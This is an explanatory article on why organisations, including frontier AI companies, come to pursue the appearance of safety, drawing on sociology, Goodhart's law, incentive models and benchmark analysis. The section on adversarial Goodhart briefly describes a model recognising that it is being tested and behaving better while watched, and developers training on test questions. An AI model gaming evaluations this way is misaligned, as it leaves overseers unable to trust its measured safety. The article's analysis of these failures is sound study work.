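# How misaligned incentives lead organisations to pursue the appearance of safety

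## What it means to pursue the appearance of safety

Organisations that work with dangerous technology have to be safe, and they also have to look safe to their funders, regulators, customers and employees. These goals usually go together. But when outsiders cannot observe safety itself and instead reward visible signs of it, such as a low accident rate, a safety department or a published policy, an organisation gains by producing those signs. It may then direct its effort towards them without anyone inside deciding to neglect safety. Sociologists have described this pattern in political parties, government offices, schools and hospitals since the early twentieth century. More recently, critics have applied it to companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), often calling it "safety-washing".

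Transocean, an oil-drilling contractor, shows how a company can look safe by its own measures in the year of a fatal disaster. In April 2010 its rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people. The following spring the company told its shareholders that 2010 had been "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". The statement appears in letters between Transocean and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator. The letters also give its basis, which was the total recordable incident rate, or the number of work injuries relative to hours worked, and a second rate for the potential severity of incidents. The 2010 cash bonuses depended partly on safety performance measured this way. The SEC pressed the company to show shareholders its record of fatalities and how the Deepwater Horizon compared with its roughly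 130 other rigs. Barr (2011), in *Bonuses come first at Transocean*, objected that the statistics ignored the eleven deaths. Counting them would probably have changed little, because an incident rate gives a death the same weight as a cut that needs stitches, and one rig has little effect on the rate for a large fleet.

### Deception, drift and ineffective work

Pursuing the appearance of safety means working to make an organisation look safe beyond the point where that work reduces danger. People come to do this in different ways.

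In deliberate deception, managers know that the safety work is thin and present it as substantial. In drift, nobody decides to deceive. Each person follows a target, a routine or a promotion path, and over some years their small adjustments move the organisation away from its purpose. In other cases, people believe in the safety work and do exactly what they promised, but the work does not reduce the danger.

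A gap between what a company says and what it does does not prove that the company is lying. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. It found that firms under identical pressure separated their policies from their practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local managers responded without coordinating across the firm, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes developed without anyone intending it.

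The remedy depends on which of these problems an organisation has. Penalties for false statements can deter deception, but they do little against drift, because the people involved are not aware of saying anything false. Correcting drift requires changing the rewards. If the method itself does not work, honesty and diligence will not help, and somebody has to test the method.

### How a means becomes an end

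Drift has been studied the longest. Its central idea is goal displacement, in which a means (a rule, a metric, a department's survival) replaces the goal it was meant to serve. The dictionary entry *goals-displacement* credits the first description to Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist who had been active in the German Social Democratic Party.

Michels, in *Political Parties* (1911, reprinted 1966), asked how parties that stood for equality ended up under the control of a few permanent leaders. He argues that workers organise because they are weak alone, and appoint delegates because thousands of members cannot debate every decision. At first the members control their delegates closely. Leagues of Italian farm workers required a four-fifths majority to elect a chief, who then needed written authority signed by every member before negotiating over wages. Many early English unions appointed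 delegates by rotation or by lot. As the duties grew more complicated, they required skill and full-time attention, and the movement began to train and pay officials. Of the 141 students at the German party's Berlin school in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the movement and 49 found posts in it directly afterwards. The other 40 had to return to manual labour. By then, many people depended on the organisation for their living and their standing.

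The party's aims changed along with its staff. The encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert* summarises his argument that the organisation's survival came to matter more than the revolution, and that leaders gave more attention to collective bargaining and municipal government. Michels did not attribute this to bad motives. He thought the leaders accepted the norms they departed from, and often did not notice that they had begun to treat the organisation's interests as the cause itself.

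Michels called the result an "iron law", which overstates it. According to the same entry, critics such as the political scientist Robert Dahl replied that he had combined several processes that can occur separately. His evidence also came largely from working-class organisations, whose leaders had unusually strong reasons to stay in office because losing it could mean returning to the factory. The result is better described as a pressure whose strength depends on how much people stand to lose if the organisation shrinks or closes.

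Robert Merton, an American sociologist, moved the argument from leaders to ordinary officials in an essay of 1940. Merton, in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), traced the change step by step:

1. A large office must behave reliably, so it writes rules and demands that its staff keep to them.
2. Demands alone do not secure obedience. Staff have to feel that keeping the rules is right, and the office encourages this feeling more strongly than the work requires, much as an engineer builds a bridge to carry more than its expected load. Pensions and promotion by seniority reward the same behaviour over a whole career.
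3. The feeling moves from the purpose to the rule. What began as an instruction becomes a habit, and the habit acquires a value of its own.
4. A case arrives that the rule's authors did not foresee, and the official applies the rule even though doing so defeats its purpose.

Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen had declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. He then joined Byrd's expedition, travelled on a ship under the American flag and stayed at an American base in Antarctica. The naturalisation bureau ruled that he had been out of the country and did not qualify.

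Merton also noted that members of a group seldom see the problem, because the rules have acquired a meaning for them that outsiders do not share. This limits what an evaluator can learn from the sincerity of staff. A safety team might introduce tests to find out whether a product is dangerous, run them before every launch, and after some years come to see completing them as the job. Its members would still sincerely describe their work as safety work.

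### Structures that win trust

Michels and Merton explain how an organisation loses sight of its purpose from within. Outside pressure can produce a similar result from the first day. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many departments, programmes and procedures exist because society expects them, whereas the usual explanation was that they coordinate the work. Professions, laws, public opinion and the courts' ideas of negligence define what a proper organisation contains. An organisation that has these parts can more easily obtain loans, donations and investment, and is better protected from blame, whether or not the parts improve anything.

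Safety is among their examples. As safety and pollution became public issues, organisations adopted the professions and programmes that had developed around them. Accountants often cannot say what a safety department contributes to the product, so they value it at the price of similar departments elsewhere.

This kind of conformity benefits an organisation most when its product is hard to evaluate. Customers and courts can judge whether a car is defective, but it is much harder to show that a school has educated a graduate badly. Meyer and Rowan include schools, government bureaucracies and research and development units among the organisations with hard-to-evaluate outputs. Safety work clearly belongs with them, because its product is the absence of accidents.

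An organisation that depends on such confidence often has a formal structure that wins trust but does not suit its daily work, and close inspection would make the mismatch public. It could defy expectations, cut itself off from outsiders, admit that the structure is for show, or promise reform, but Meyer and Rowan considered each only a partial solution. The more durable arrangement is decoupling, a gap between the formal structure and the work. Managers delegate to professionals and do not look closely at what they do. Goals become vague, data on results disappear from view, and activities replace outcomes: "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." People inside and outside the organisation maintain the arrangement by assuming good faith and overlooking anomalies. Meyer and Rowan supported this account with illustrations rather than measurements, so their paper explains why decoupling happens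 but not how common it is.

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. Policy–practice decoupling, which *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* (Haack and Schoeneborn, 2014) calls the "classic" notion, is a gap between what an organisation's rules require and what its people do. Means–ends decoupling is a gap between what people do and the result it should produce. If a company's rules require it to test every product for a certain danger and it skips the test, that is policy–practice decoupling. If it runs every test but the tests cannot detect the danger, that is means–ends decoupling.

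Bromley and Powell consider means–ends decoupling more widespread and more consequential than policy–practice decoupling. They argue that demands for accountability and transparency push organisations to bring practice into line with policy, but where nobody can see clearly how an activity relates to its goal, the same demands lead to more monitoring of the activity. Internal structures become more complicated, reforms follow one another, and resources often shift from the core goal to accounting for it. An auditor who confirms that a company did everything it promised has therefore ruled out only policy–practice decoupling. Research on corporate responsibility has had a similar limit, and *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls on scholars to move on from whether companies carry out their programmes to what the programmes do for the environment and society. Where the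 policy is a legal duty, a company can satisfy it with structures and documents that leave conduct unchanged, which scholars call symbolic compliance.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

A related failure can arise when organisations use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, in a discussion of monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. The general point, now known as Goodhart's law, is that a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal once people are rewarded for the proxy. The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social statistics in the same decade and added that the pressure also damages the activity being measured. When test scores become the aim of teaching, they become a worse measure of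 what pupils know, and the teaching gets worse. The measured score can be written as M = G + E, where G is the real goal and E is everything else that moves the score. As long as nobody gains from M, changes in M may be a fair guide to changes in G. Once pay depends on M, people put their effort wherever an hour of work raises M most, which may well be E. The goal can also have parts that M barely reflects. A drilling company that pays bonuses on its incident rate has good reason to prevent slips and falls, which are frequent, but gains almost nothing on that measure by preventing blowouts, which are rare.

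### From greenwashing to safety-washing

The everyday word for this kind of conduct is "greenwashing", which came from environmental campaigners and means misleading people into thinking that a company or product is better for the environment than it is. *Beware safety-washing*, a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes two accounts of the word's origin. One traces it to 1960s hotel notices asking guests to reuse their towels, which also saved the hotels laundry costs. The other credits Jay Westerveld with the word and says he concluded that the real aim of such gestures was often profit.

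The term "ethics-washing" applies the idea to technology. The same post cites a *Forbes* article that describes AI ethics-washing as lip service or window dressing and sorts the people who do it into four groups: the ignorant, those whose good intentions slipped, those who stretch the truth, and those who lie outright. The first two groups don't intend to deceive, which fits what Crilly and colleagues found in multinationals.

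In 2022 a post titled *Safetywashing* appeared on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long discussed the risks of advanced AI. It opened with the example of a two-acre butterfly preserve owned by the oil company Chevron. The preserve reportedly costs little to maintain and has featured in many millions of dollars' worth of television advertising, though the post took these figures from a book and warned that they might mislead. The post predicted that as money and attention flowed into AI safety, more people would have an incentive to present their projects as safer than they were. It proposed the word "safetywashing" to help people notice this. The word was not entirely new; one commenter remembered hearing it often in AI ethics circles in 2018.

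The word "safety-washing" now has two senses. The older one concerns a company's public image. In the examples in *Beware safety-washing*, a company picks whichever idea of safety is most convenient, or sets up a safety team, shows it to journalists and gives it little power. Such accusations are now routine. In September 2026, Legum's *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* criticised Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had just published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and called his remedies "relatively toothless". The newer sense is technical and concerns benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models. In 2024, Richard Ren and co-authors used the word for presenting progress on a benchmark as progress in safety when the scores mostly rise with a model's general ability. Both senses fit a single definition of safety-washing, which is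 presenting work or products as contributing to safety when they contribute little or nothing, whether or not the people doing it have deceived themselves.

The term "safety-washing" is easy to abuse. A commenter on *Beware safety-washing* pointed out that anyone can look at a factory's carbon emissions, whereas nobody yet knows the correct approach to AI safety. A researcher who works on present-day harms because they seem more urgent than human extinction may sincerely call that work safety, but it can look like safety-washing to a colleague with other priorities. The commenter feared that the word would become "a bludgeon", and the post's author accepted the point. A fair accusation therefore has to name the danger the work claims to reduce and show that the work does not reduce it.

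### Frontier AI companies and their safety frameworks

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and carry out long tasks on a computer. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They are a natural place to look for the pattern because OpenAI and Anthropic began with public missions to make advanced AI safe or beneficial, and all three companies compete to release better models and know far more about those models than outsiders do. The gravest harms they warn about have not occurred, so there is no accident rate by which to judge their safety.

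Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a set of published rules for testing models for severe risks and responding to those risks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework date from 2023, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework dates from 2024. A framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards or hold a model back. One threshold might be the point where a model could give a beginner serious help in making a biological weapon. *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), published by The AI Downside, an anonymous website critical of the industry, acknowledges that the promise to stop at a stated danger level is new. It also lists as weaknesses that each company writes its own thresholds, runs its own tests, judges its own compliance and can revise the rules, and that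 OpenAI has added a clause letting it lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model first.

The tests, called evaluations, are structured checks of what an AI model can do or tends to do. To measure hacking ability, testers might put a model in front of a mock company network and record whether it breaks in. The result is a proxy, because a low score can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Both kinds of decoupling can therefore occur within one framework. A company can skip an evaluation or release the model despite the result, and it can also run every evaluation faithfully and still miss a dangerous ability.

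### Whether appearances can improve practice

There is a respectable argument for judging such companies less severely. A company that promises safety for the sake of its image has still made a promise. Employees join because of it, journalists quote it, and customers and regulators come to rely on it, which makes the promise harder to break. Michels, though a pessimist, ended his book with a similar point, in a fable about a dying peasant who tells his sons that there is treasure in the field. They find none, but their digging improves the soil.

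Events in the autumn of 2026 lend this some support. *Safety claims are becoming legal claims* (Neely, 2026), a consultant's commentary on news reports, describes lawsuits by the attorneys general of eight American states, who allege that OpenAI deceived consumers about the safety of ChatGPT, particularly for children. No court has yet tested the allegations. The lawsuits concern what the company said about its product, so a safety claim made for marketing can now create a legal risk. Neely also describes an arrangement that Anthropic announced in October with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR staff work on Anthropic's hardware, close to its risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto the assessments they publish, but it may require redactions in categories that it defines. Amodei's September essay, which Legum had found toothless, proposed, among other remedies, that companies give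 outside evaluators access like that of an employee. In this case, practice followed the public statement within about a month.

Expectations can also have the opposite effect. A company that fears lawsuits may improve its conduct, or it may just make fewer, vaguer promises. And if a label is enough to earn public approval, as *Beware safety-washing* argues, the company has less reason to do the expensive work behind it, and competitors who do that work gain nothing by it. The disagreement comes down largely to whether the audience for a promise can check it later. Breaking a promise has consequences if they can, but otherwise making it may be all the company needs to do.

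The evidence so far is thin. In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies, and later from sixteen in all. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) recounts that a year later the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven what they had done, and six replied. She found that companies had taken steps on red-teaming (paying people to attack a model in search of flaws) and on watermarking AI output, and had invested in safety research. There was less sign of progress on sharing information and on reporting to the public and third parties, which would let outsiders check the other commitments. The commitments may not have caused the steps that companies did take, since a company has its own reasons to look for flaws in its product.

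To tell whether appearing safe leads companies to change their practices or substitutes for doing so, researchers would need to know what each company did before and after making its promise, and what comparable companies did that made no promise. The most informative promises are those whose safeguards later delayed a release or lost the company a customer. If appearing safe changes practice, companies should mostly keep such promises, and the gap between what they say and what they do should narrow over the years, fastest where outsiders can check. If it substitutes for practice, the gap should persist, and companies should tend to rewrite a promise shortly before it would bind them. Even a record of kept promises would leave open the means–ends question of whether the practices reduce the danger, which someone would have to measure separately.

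## Working out what an organisation is rewarded for

Every organisation depends on people who can give or take away something it needs, such as money, customers, staff or permission to operate. We can largely predict where an organisation will put its effort from what those people can see when they decide whether to support it. An outsider can work out much of this without access to the safety work.

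The management scholar Steven Kerr described the usual mistake in a 1975 article, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". He collected cases of people complaining about behaviour that they themselves rewarded. Universities hoped for good teaching but promoted staff for research. Orphanages existed to place children with families, but their budgets, staff and directors' standing grew with the number of children living there, so directors gained by making adoption difficult. Kerr thought that people who set rewards favour measures that look objective and parts of a job that are easy to see. He also allowed that some are hypocrites who get exactly the behaviour they want and only claim to want something else. He advised finding out what behaviour an organisation currently rewards before blaming anyone's motivation.

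Pay is only one of the rewards to look for. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), a reply to Kerr, objects that accounting research after him increasingly reduced the "reward system" to incentive pay and stopped examining the other ways companies steer behaviour. A safety team that never receives a bonus may still learn that it will be thanked for favourable test results and called into meetings over awkward ones.

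### Listing who rewards the organisation

The exercise takes five steps:

1. List everyone who can give the organisation something it needs, or withhold it.
2. For each of them, write down what they can observe at the moment they decide. What they say they care about belongs in a separate column, if anywhere.
3. Note how soon after the organisation acts the reward or punishment arrives.
4. Pick a piece of safety work that outsiders cannot see, suppose that the organisation quietly stopped doing it, and go down the list asking who would notice and when.
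5. Check the answers against past decisions. If a customer left, a funder declined to renew a grant or a regulator opened an inquiry, find out what prompted it.

The table below shows a possible first attempt for a frontier AI company or a safety research group. The entries are rough judgements about the typical case, and anyone using the method should replace them with facts about the organisation they are studying.

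| Who | What they can give or withhold | What they can usually observe | How soon they respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors and suppliers of computing power | Capital, chips, data-centre capacity | Revenue, growth, product releases, legal filings | At each funding round or contract |
| Business customers | Revenue | Price, ability, errors in their own use, completed questionnaires | Weeks to months, longer once they depend on the product |
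| Recruits and staff | Scarce skills | Reputation and publications before joining, daily conduct afterwards | Months |
| Regulators | Permission, fines | Documents the company files, reported incidents | Often years, and often after harm |
| Philanthropic funders | Grants | Proposals, papers, the opinion of other researchers | At each renewal |
| Press | Public standing | Announcements, leaks, visible accidents | Days |

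The people who respond fastest see releases, revenue, announcements and visible errors. Hardly anyone in the table, apart from some of the staff, can tell whether a company searched hard for a danger or gave up early. A company may also avoid the cost of safeguards by reporting that its model lacks a dangerous ability.

Step 2 needs care, because the same act can hurt an organisation with one audience and not with another. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, the document an American company submits before selling shares to the public. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that its section on risks ran to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the risks listed included "catastrophic or existential risks to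 humanity" from the company's own technology. Such a sentence might reduce sales if it appeared in an advertisement, but in a share offering it helps protect the company, because investors can sue over a risk that the company left out.

The rest of the filing also suits an audience of investors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read it closely and concluded that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic wanted to claim a large mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. If he is right, the filing is poor evidence that Anthropic does either much or little for safety, and better evidence of what it believes investors will pay for.

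The list of audiences is limited because it records the pressures on people but not what they do. Some people do careful work that nobody rewards. Economists have shown why rewarding visible work can lead people to do less of this careful work than their conscience would otherwise support.

### The multitask model

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer and a worker who has several tasks, or one task with several aspects. Its leading example is a teacher who should teach both the basic skills that exams measure and higher-order thinking, which exams do not measure.

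The worker chooses an amount of effort for each task, written as a list t = (t₁, …, tₙ), and bears a personal cost C(t). The efforts are worth B(t) to the employer, who cannot see them directly and relies on signals x = μ(t) + ε, where ε is random error. Pay is a fixed sum β plus a rate α for each signal. Because the signals are noisy, strong incentives expose the worker to luck, and a worker who dislikes risk has to be compensated for that. The best contract maximises the joint gain

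B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα,

where r is the worker's dislike of risk and Σ describes the size of the errors. The contract has to allow for the worker's freedom to choose. If each signal measures one effort directly, the worker increases that effort until the cost of a little more equals the rate paid for it.

For the teacher, only basic skills (task 1) produce a signal. If the teacher does some of both tasks, the best rate of pay for exam results is

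α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task, and σ₁² is the noise in the exam. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes harder as the teacher does more of it. The important term is C₁₂, which describes how much harder one task becomes as the teacher does more of the other. When it is positive, the tasks compete for the same time and attention, and the formula subtracts the thinking skills pupils lose from the basic skills they gain. If the loss is large enough, the best rate is zero or negative, however accurate the exam. When C₁₂ is negative, doing more of one task makes the other easier, and the best rate goes up.

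The result depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption, missing from earlier models, that people do some work without extra pay because they like doing it up to a point. Teachers, for example, teach some thinking skills without being rewarded for it. A strong reward for something else can destroy this voluntary effort. In another of their examples, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention and the builder can shift effort freely between the two, the homeowner does better to pay a fixed fee than to offer any bonus for finishing on time, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

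### A worked example for safety work

The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate for any real company. Let a be the safety effort that outsiders can see, such as published policies and benchmark results, and let b be the effort they cannot see, such as looking for faults that no test covers. The cost of both together is

½(a² + b²) + gab,

where g measures how much the two compete for the same people and time. Outsiders reward visible effort at a rate w. Nobody outside rewards hidden effort, but the company's own concern for safety makes each unit of it worth m. The company therefore chooses a and b to maximise wa + mb minus the cost. At the best choice, w = a + gb and m = b + ga, which gives

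a = (w − gm)/(1 − g²) and b = (m − gw)/(1 − g²).

With g = 0.5 and m = 1, a growing reward for visible effort has these effects:

| Reward for visible effort, w | Visible effort, a | Hidden effort, b | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

The company cares as much about safety in the last row as in the first, since m never changes. But visible work now takes up the engineers, computing time and management attention that hidden work needs, so each hour of hidden work is harder to spare than before. Total effort rises by half, and an outsider who counts safety staff or safety spending would report an improvement.

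Whether the danger rises or falls depends on how much each kind of work achieves. Suppose a unit of visible effort reduces the danger by p and a unit of hidden effort reduces it by q. As long as the company does some of both, a higher w makes the product safer only if p is greater than gq. This condition comes from putting this example's costs into the numerator of the teacher formula. With g = 0.5, rewarding visible work more makes the product less safe if hidden work is more than twice as effective as visible work.

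The crowding-out disappears if the tasks do not compete. With g = 0, hidden effort stays at 1 whatever the value of w. If the tasks help each other, so that g = −0.5, hidden effort rises from 2 to 2.33 to 2.67 as w goes from 1 to 1.5 to 2. This could happen where a company builds a logging system to produce the incident reports it has to publish, and its engineers also use the system to find faults. When the tasks do compete, hidden effort can still recover if outsiders learn to observe b. If they begin to pay 1 per unit for it, on top of the company's own concern, while w stays at 2, hidden effort rises from 0 to 1.33. A rich company can also weaken the competition over time by hiring for both tasks, though it cannot get much more time from a few experts in the week before a launch.

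Holmstrom and Milgrom point to some evidence that firms behave as the theory predicts. In the electronics industry, difficulty in measuring an individual's sales was the best predictor that a firm would use its own salespeople instead of independent agents on commission. Fast-food franchisees, who also gain from the long-term value of their restaurants, keep at least 90% of sales after royalties, while the salaried managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. This evidence comes from sales and fast food, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how large its effect is in safety work.

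Under the model, a manager can also weaken the reward for the measured task, or give the easily measured tasks to one person and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, so that strong incentives for the first person don't draw effort away from the hard-to-measure work. For example, a company could separate the staff who answer customers' safety questionnaires from the staff who search for unknown faults, and protect the second group's budget. But an employer can balance a worker's incentives because it sets all of them, whereas a company's investors, customers and regulators each set their own incentives for the company, and none of them is responsible for the combined effect.

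### When customers cannot act on what they see

Hidden work can also suffer when nothing competes with it for staff time. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a vendor selling an AI system to a customer. The vendor decides how open the system will be to inspection and how much to spend on reducing harm. The customer buys if the system meets a fixed minimum of openness, such as one set by a procurement rule, and then decides how closely to monitor it. If something goes wrong, the regulator can penalise the vendor only with usable evidence, which both openness and monitoring make more likely.

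The vendor meets the minimum exactly and stops there. Any further openness would cost money and make penalties more likely. It reduces harm only as far as the threat of penalties justifies:

e = (λF/k)(H + Δ).

Here e is the amount of harm reduction, λF is the scale of the penalties and k is the cost of reducing harm. H is the pressure from evidence produced by the vendor's openness and the customer's monitoring, and Δ is the pressure from independent audits. Burnat and Davidson call it "proxy compliance" when the vendor satisfies the visible requirement but reduces harm by less than would be best for society.

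Lock-in makes this worse. A customer that has built its work around one system and would find it expensive to leave can do little with evidence of a problem, so it monitors less. Evidence then becomes rarer, and the vendor has less reason to spend on safety. In the paper's example, the chance of harm is 0.6 if the vendor does nothing. With high switching costs and no independent audit, the vendor reduces it by 0.23. Lower switching costs raise the reduction to 0.33. Adding strong independent audits raises it to the full 0.6, and an audit pressure of about 0.42 would achieve the same even with a locked-in customer. Incident reports that go directly to the regulator also help, as does liability that depends on the harm itself rather than on evidence the vendor controls.

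In the multitask example, more reward for visible work reduced the hidden work, but in Burnat and Davidson's model a higher minimum standard increases harm reduction. This is because the visible thing in their model is openness, which produces evidence. A customer who demands access to test records therefore changes the vendor's incentives in a way that demanding a signed statement of principles would not.

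The model covers a single vendor making a single decision, and its numbers are not calibrated to any real market. It leaves out reputation and any concern the vendor itself might have about harm. Its strongest remedy also assumes that audits are actually independent, but auditors and their clients can share an interest in looking rigorous.

### Which firms in a supply chain underinvest

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, makes the more hopeful assumption that accidents reliably cost somebody money. In the paper's scenario, one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can add further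 training with their own data before they compete for business.

The competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the profits of the industry as a whole. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so part of its gain is their loss. The provider may invest too little, because its training benefits every firm that uses the model but bargaining leaves it with only part of that benefit. The firms would together be willing to pay for more training, but they negotiate separately and no one pools their money.

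Tighter competition does not always help, because it can shrink profits so much that firms spend less on everything, including safety. Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider does not help either, since in Tsoy's model the provider recovers the cost through higher fees and investment stays the same. New liability has more effect, provided training can reduce the accidents.

Tsoy analyses only everyday errors that become rarer with more training data, and excludes catastrophic risks. The main version of the analysis also assumes that the provider loses no reputation when its model fails. Within those limits, the company that builds the model is likely to underinvest in safety, though it is also best placed to prevent severe harm. A travel agency has good reason to test whether a chatbot misstates its refund policy, but almost no reason to test whether the same model could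 help someone attack a power grid.

### Whether only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier

Some critics of AI companies think these incentives matter less than who can afford to compete. Staying at the frontier requires enormous computing power, which only large technology companies and very large investors can pay for. These backers expect a return, so they will hesitate to fund a company that might withhold a finished model for safety reasons beyond its legal liability when they could fund a rival that would sell such a model. A safety-minded company must therefore act as though it were maximising profit, or lose its backing to one that does. The critics conclude that unusual corporate structures and voluntary safety rules will last only until they become expensive, and that the public should rely on law instead.

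The argument is about which companies survive, so it can hold even if everyone involved is sincere. Its best-known example is from November 2023, when the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing power, offered jobs to Altman and the staff who wanted to follow him, and within days he was reinstated.

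The fact that investors want a return is weak evidence that a company must maximise profit. A company can set terms when investors are competing to fund it. According to Mowshowitz's account of the October 2026 filing, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, and its cash flow for the first half of the year was positive. Mowshowitz also reports that a special class of shares will let the founders largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay. Under these conditions, shareholders cannot easily force a release.

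The same filing shows another source of pressure. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash, so most of that money will have to come from future sales or investors. He also reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Contracts and competitors can push a company towards faster releases even when no shareholder has the votes to do so. Founder control leaves room to resist, but how much it improves safety depends on what the founders want. This is m in the worked example, and it is the hardest quantity for an outsider to observe.

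Even the critics accept that safety is often profitable. Businesses want models that follow instructions and behave predictably, and much of the research that makes models safer also makes them easier to sell. Tsoy's model supports this, since safety earns the provider higher fees even though accidents do not damage its reputation. Real providers have a further incentive to be safe because accidents can damage theirs.

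Reputation is an imprecise reward, however. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that customers can judge the reputation of a firm or a whole industry more easily than the quality of a particular product. If they judge AI companies as a group, the companies share both the benefit of one another's care and the blame for one another's carelessness, so each has less reason to be careful. Insurance might correct this, because an insurer that examines a product before covering it gives customers a sign of quality that they could not get themselves. Several insurers and start-ups have begun to offer such cover for AI, but according to the paper it is too early to say whether developers take more care as a result.

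Both rewards are also strongest for preventing failures that customers experience. A business may switch to a competitor if the model it bought invents a refund policy, but a model that would help a stranger make a biological weapon can still meet that business's needs for years. A good record on reliability is therefore weak evidence about a company's work on severe risks, and an assessor should ask for separate evidence of that work.

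## Testing whether a safety metric measures safety

Companies usually present evidence about severe risks as test scores. Each score is a sum, M = G + E, where G is the safety the score should reflect and E is everything else that affects it. To judge a score, an assessor needs to know what could raise E and whether E already explains most of the differences in score between models.

### Four ways a proxy fails

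The AI safety researchers David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever proxy and goal correlate imperfectly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. In safety work, a company might test twenty versions of a model for resistance to misuse and release the one with the best score. That version is probably safer than average, but it probably also had some luck with the questions. If G and E are independent and normally distributed, and we measure everything from its average, the expected safety of a version with score M is

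M × var(G) / (var(G) + var(E)).

If safety and luck contribute equally to the variation in scores, a version that scores ten points above average is only about five points safer than average. An assessor can lower the top score to correct for luck, or retest that version on new questions.

In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. A model that refuses more dangerous requests is usually safer, but if a company pushes the refusal rate as high as it will go, the model may refuse a nurse who needs to know which dose of a medicine is fatal. The severity of the problem depends on how often the metric's error, E, is very large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the effect is weak when E follows a normal distribution. When E follows a power law with a thicker tail than actual safety, G, extreme errors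 are more common than extreme safety. Among the highest-scoring models, G then tends to fall as the metric, M, rises, which a good correlation across all models can hide.

Causal Goodhart arises when something else produces both the proxy and the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes an automatic judge that learns to give long answers higher scores because informative answers tend to be long. Training a model to raise those scores produces longer answers that are no better. The length of a safety report could mislead in the same way. Careful companies have more to report, so length may be a fair sign of care, but publishing a longer report will not make a careless company careful. Evaluators can check for this problem by changing the proxy alone and seeing whether the goal changes too.

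In adversarial Goodhart, someone with other aims deliberately raises the proxy. A developer can train on questions like those in the test, and a model can recognise a test and behave better while it lasts. The 2022 paper's experiments did not cover this because its models were too weak to attempt it. Newer models at least notice tests. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, reports that the model mentioned being tested in 9% of the scenarios in a safety audit, and that it might also have noticed at other times without saying so. A model has to notice a test before it can game it, but noticing does not prove gaming. Outside testers with unpublished questions can stop a developer from training on the test, though a model may still recognise that it is being tested.

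### Comparing safety scores with general ability

For AI benchmarks, one large source of E is a model's general ability. Richard Ren and co-authors developed a way to detect its influence in *Safetywashing*, their 2024 paper on benchmarks:

1. Run many models through ordinary ability tests. They used 26 chat models and 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They repeated the analysis on 27 base models, which have not yet had the training that turns a model into an assistant.
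2. Rescale each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. Statisticians call this the first principal component. It captured 71% of the variation among the chat models, and it gives each model a single capability score.
3. Score the same models on a safety benchmark, reversing the scale where necessary so that higher means safer. Then calculate the Spearman correlation between the safety scores and the capability scores.

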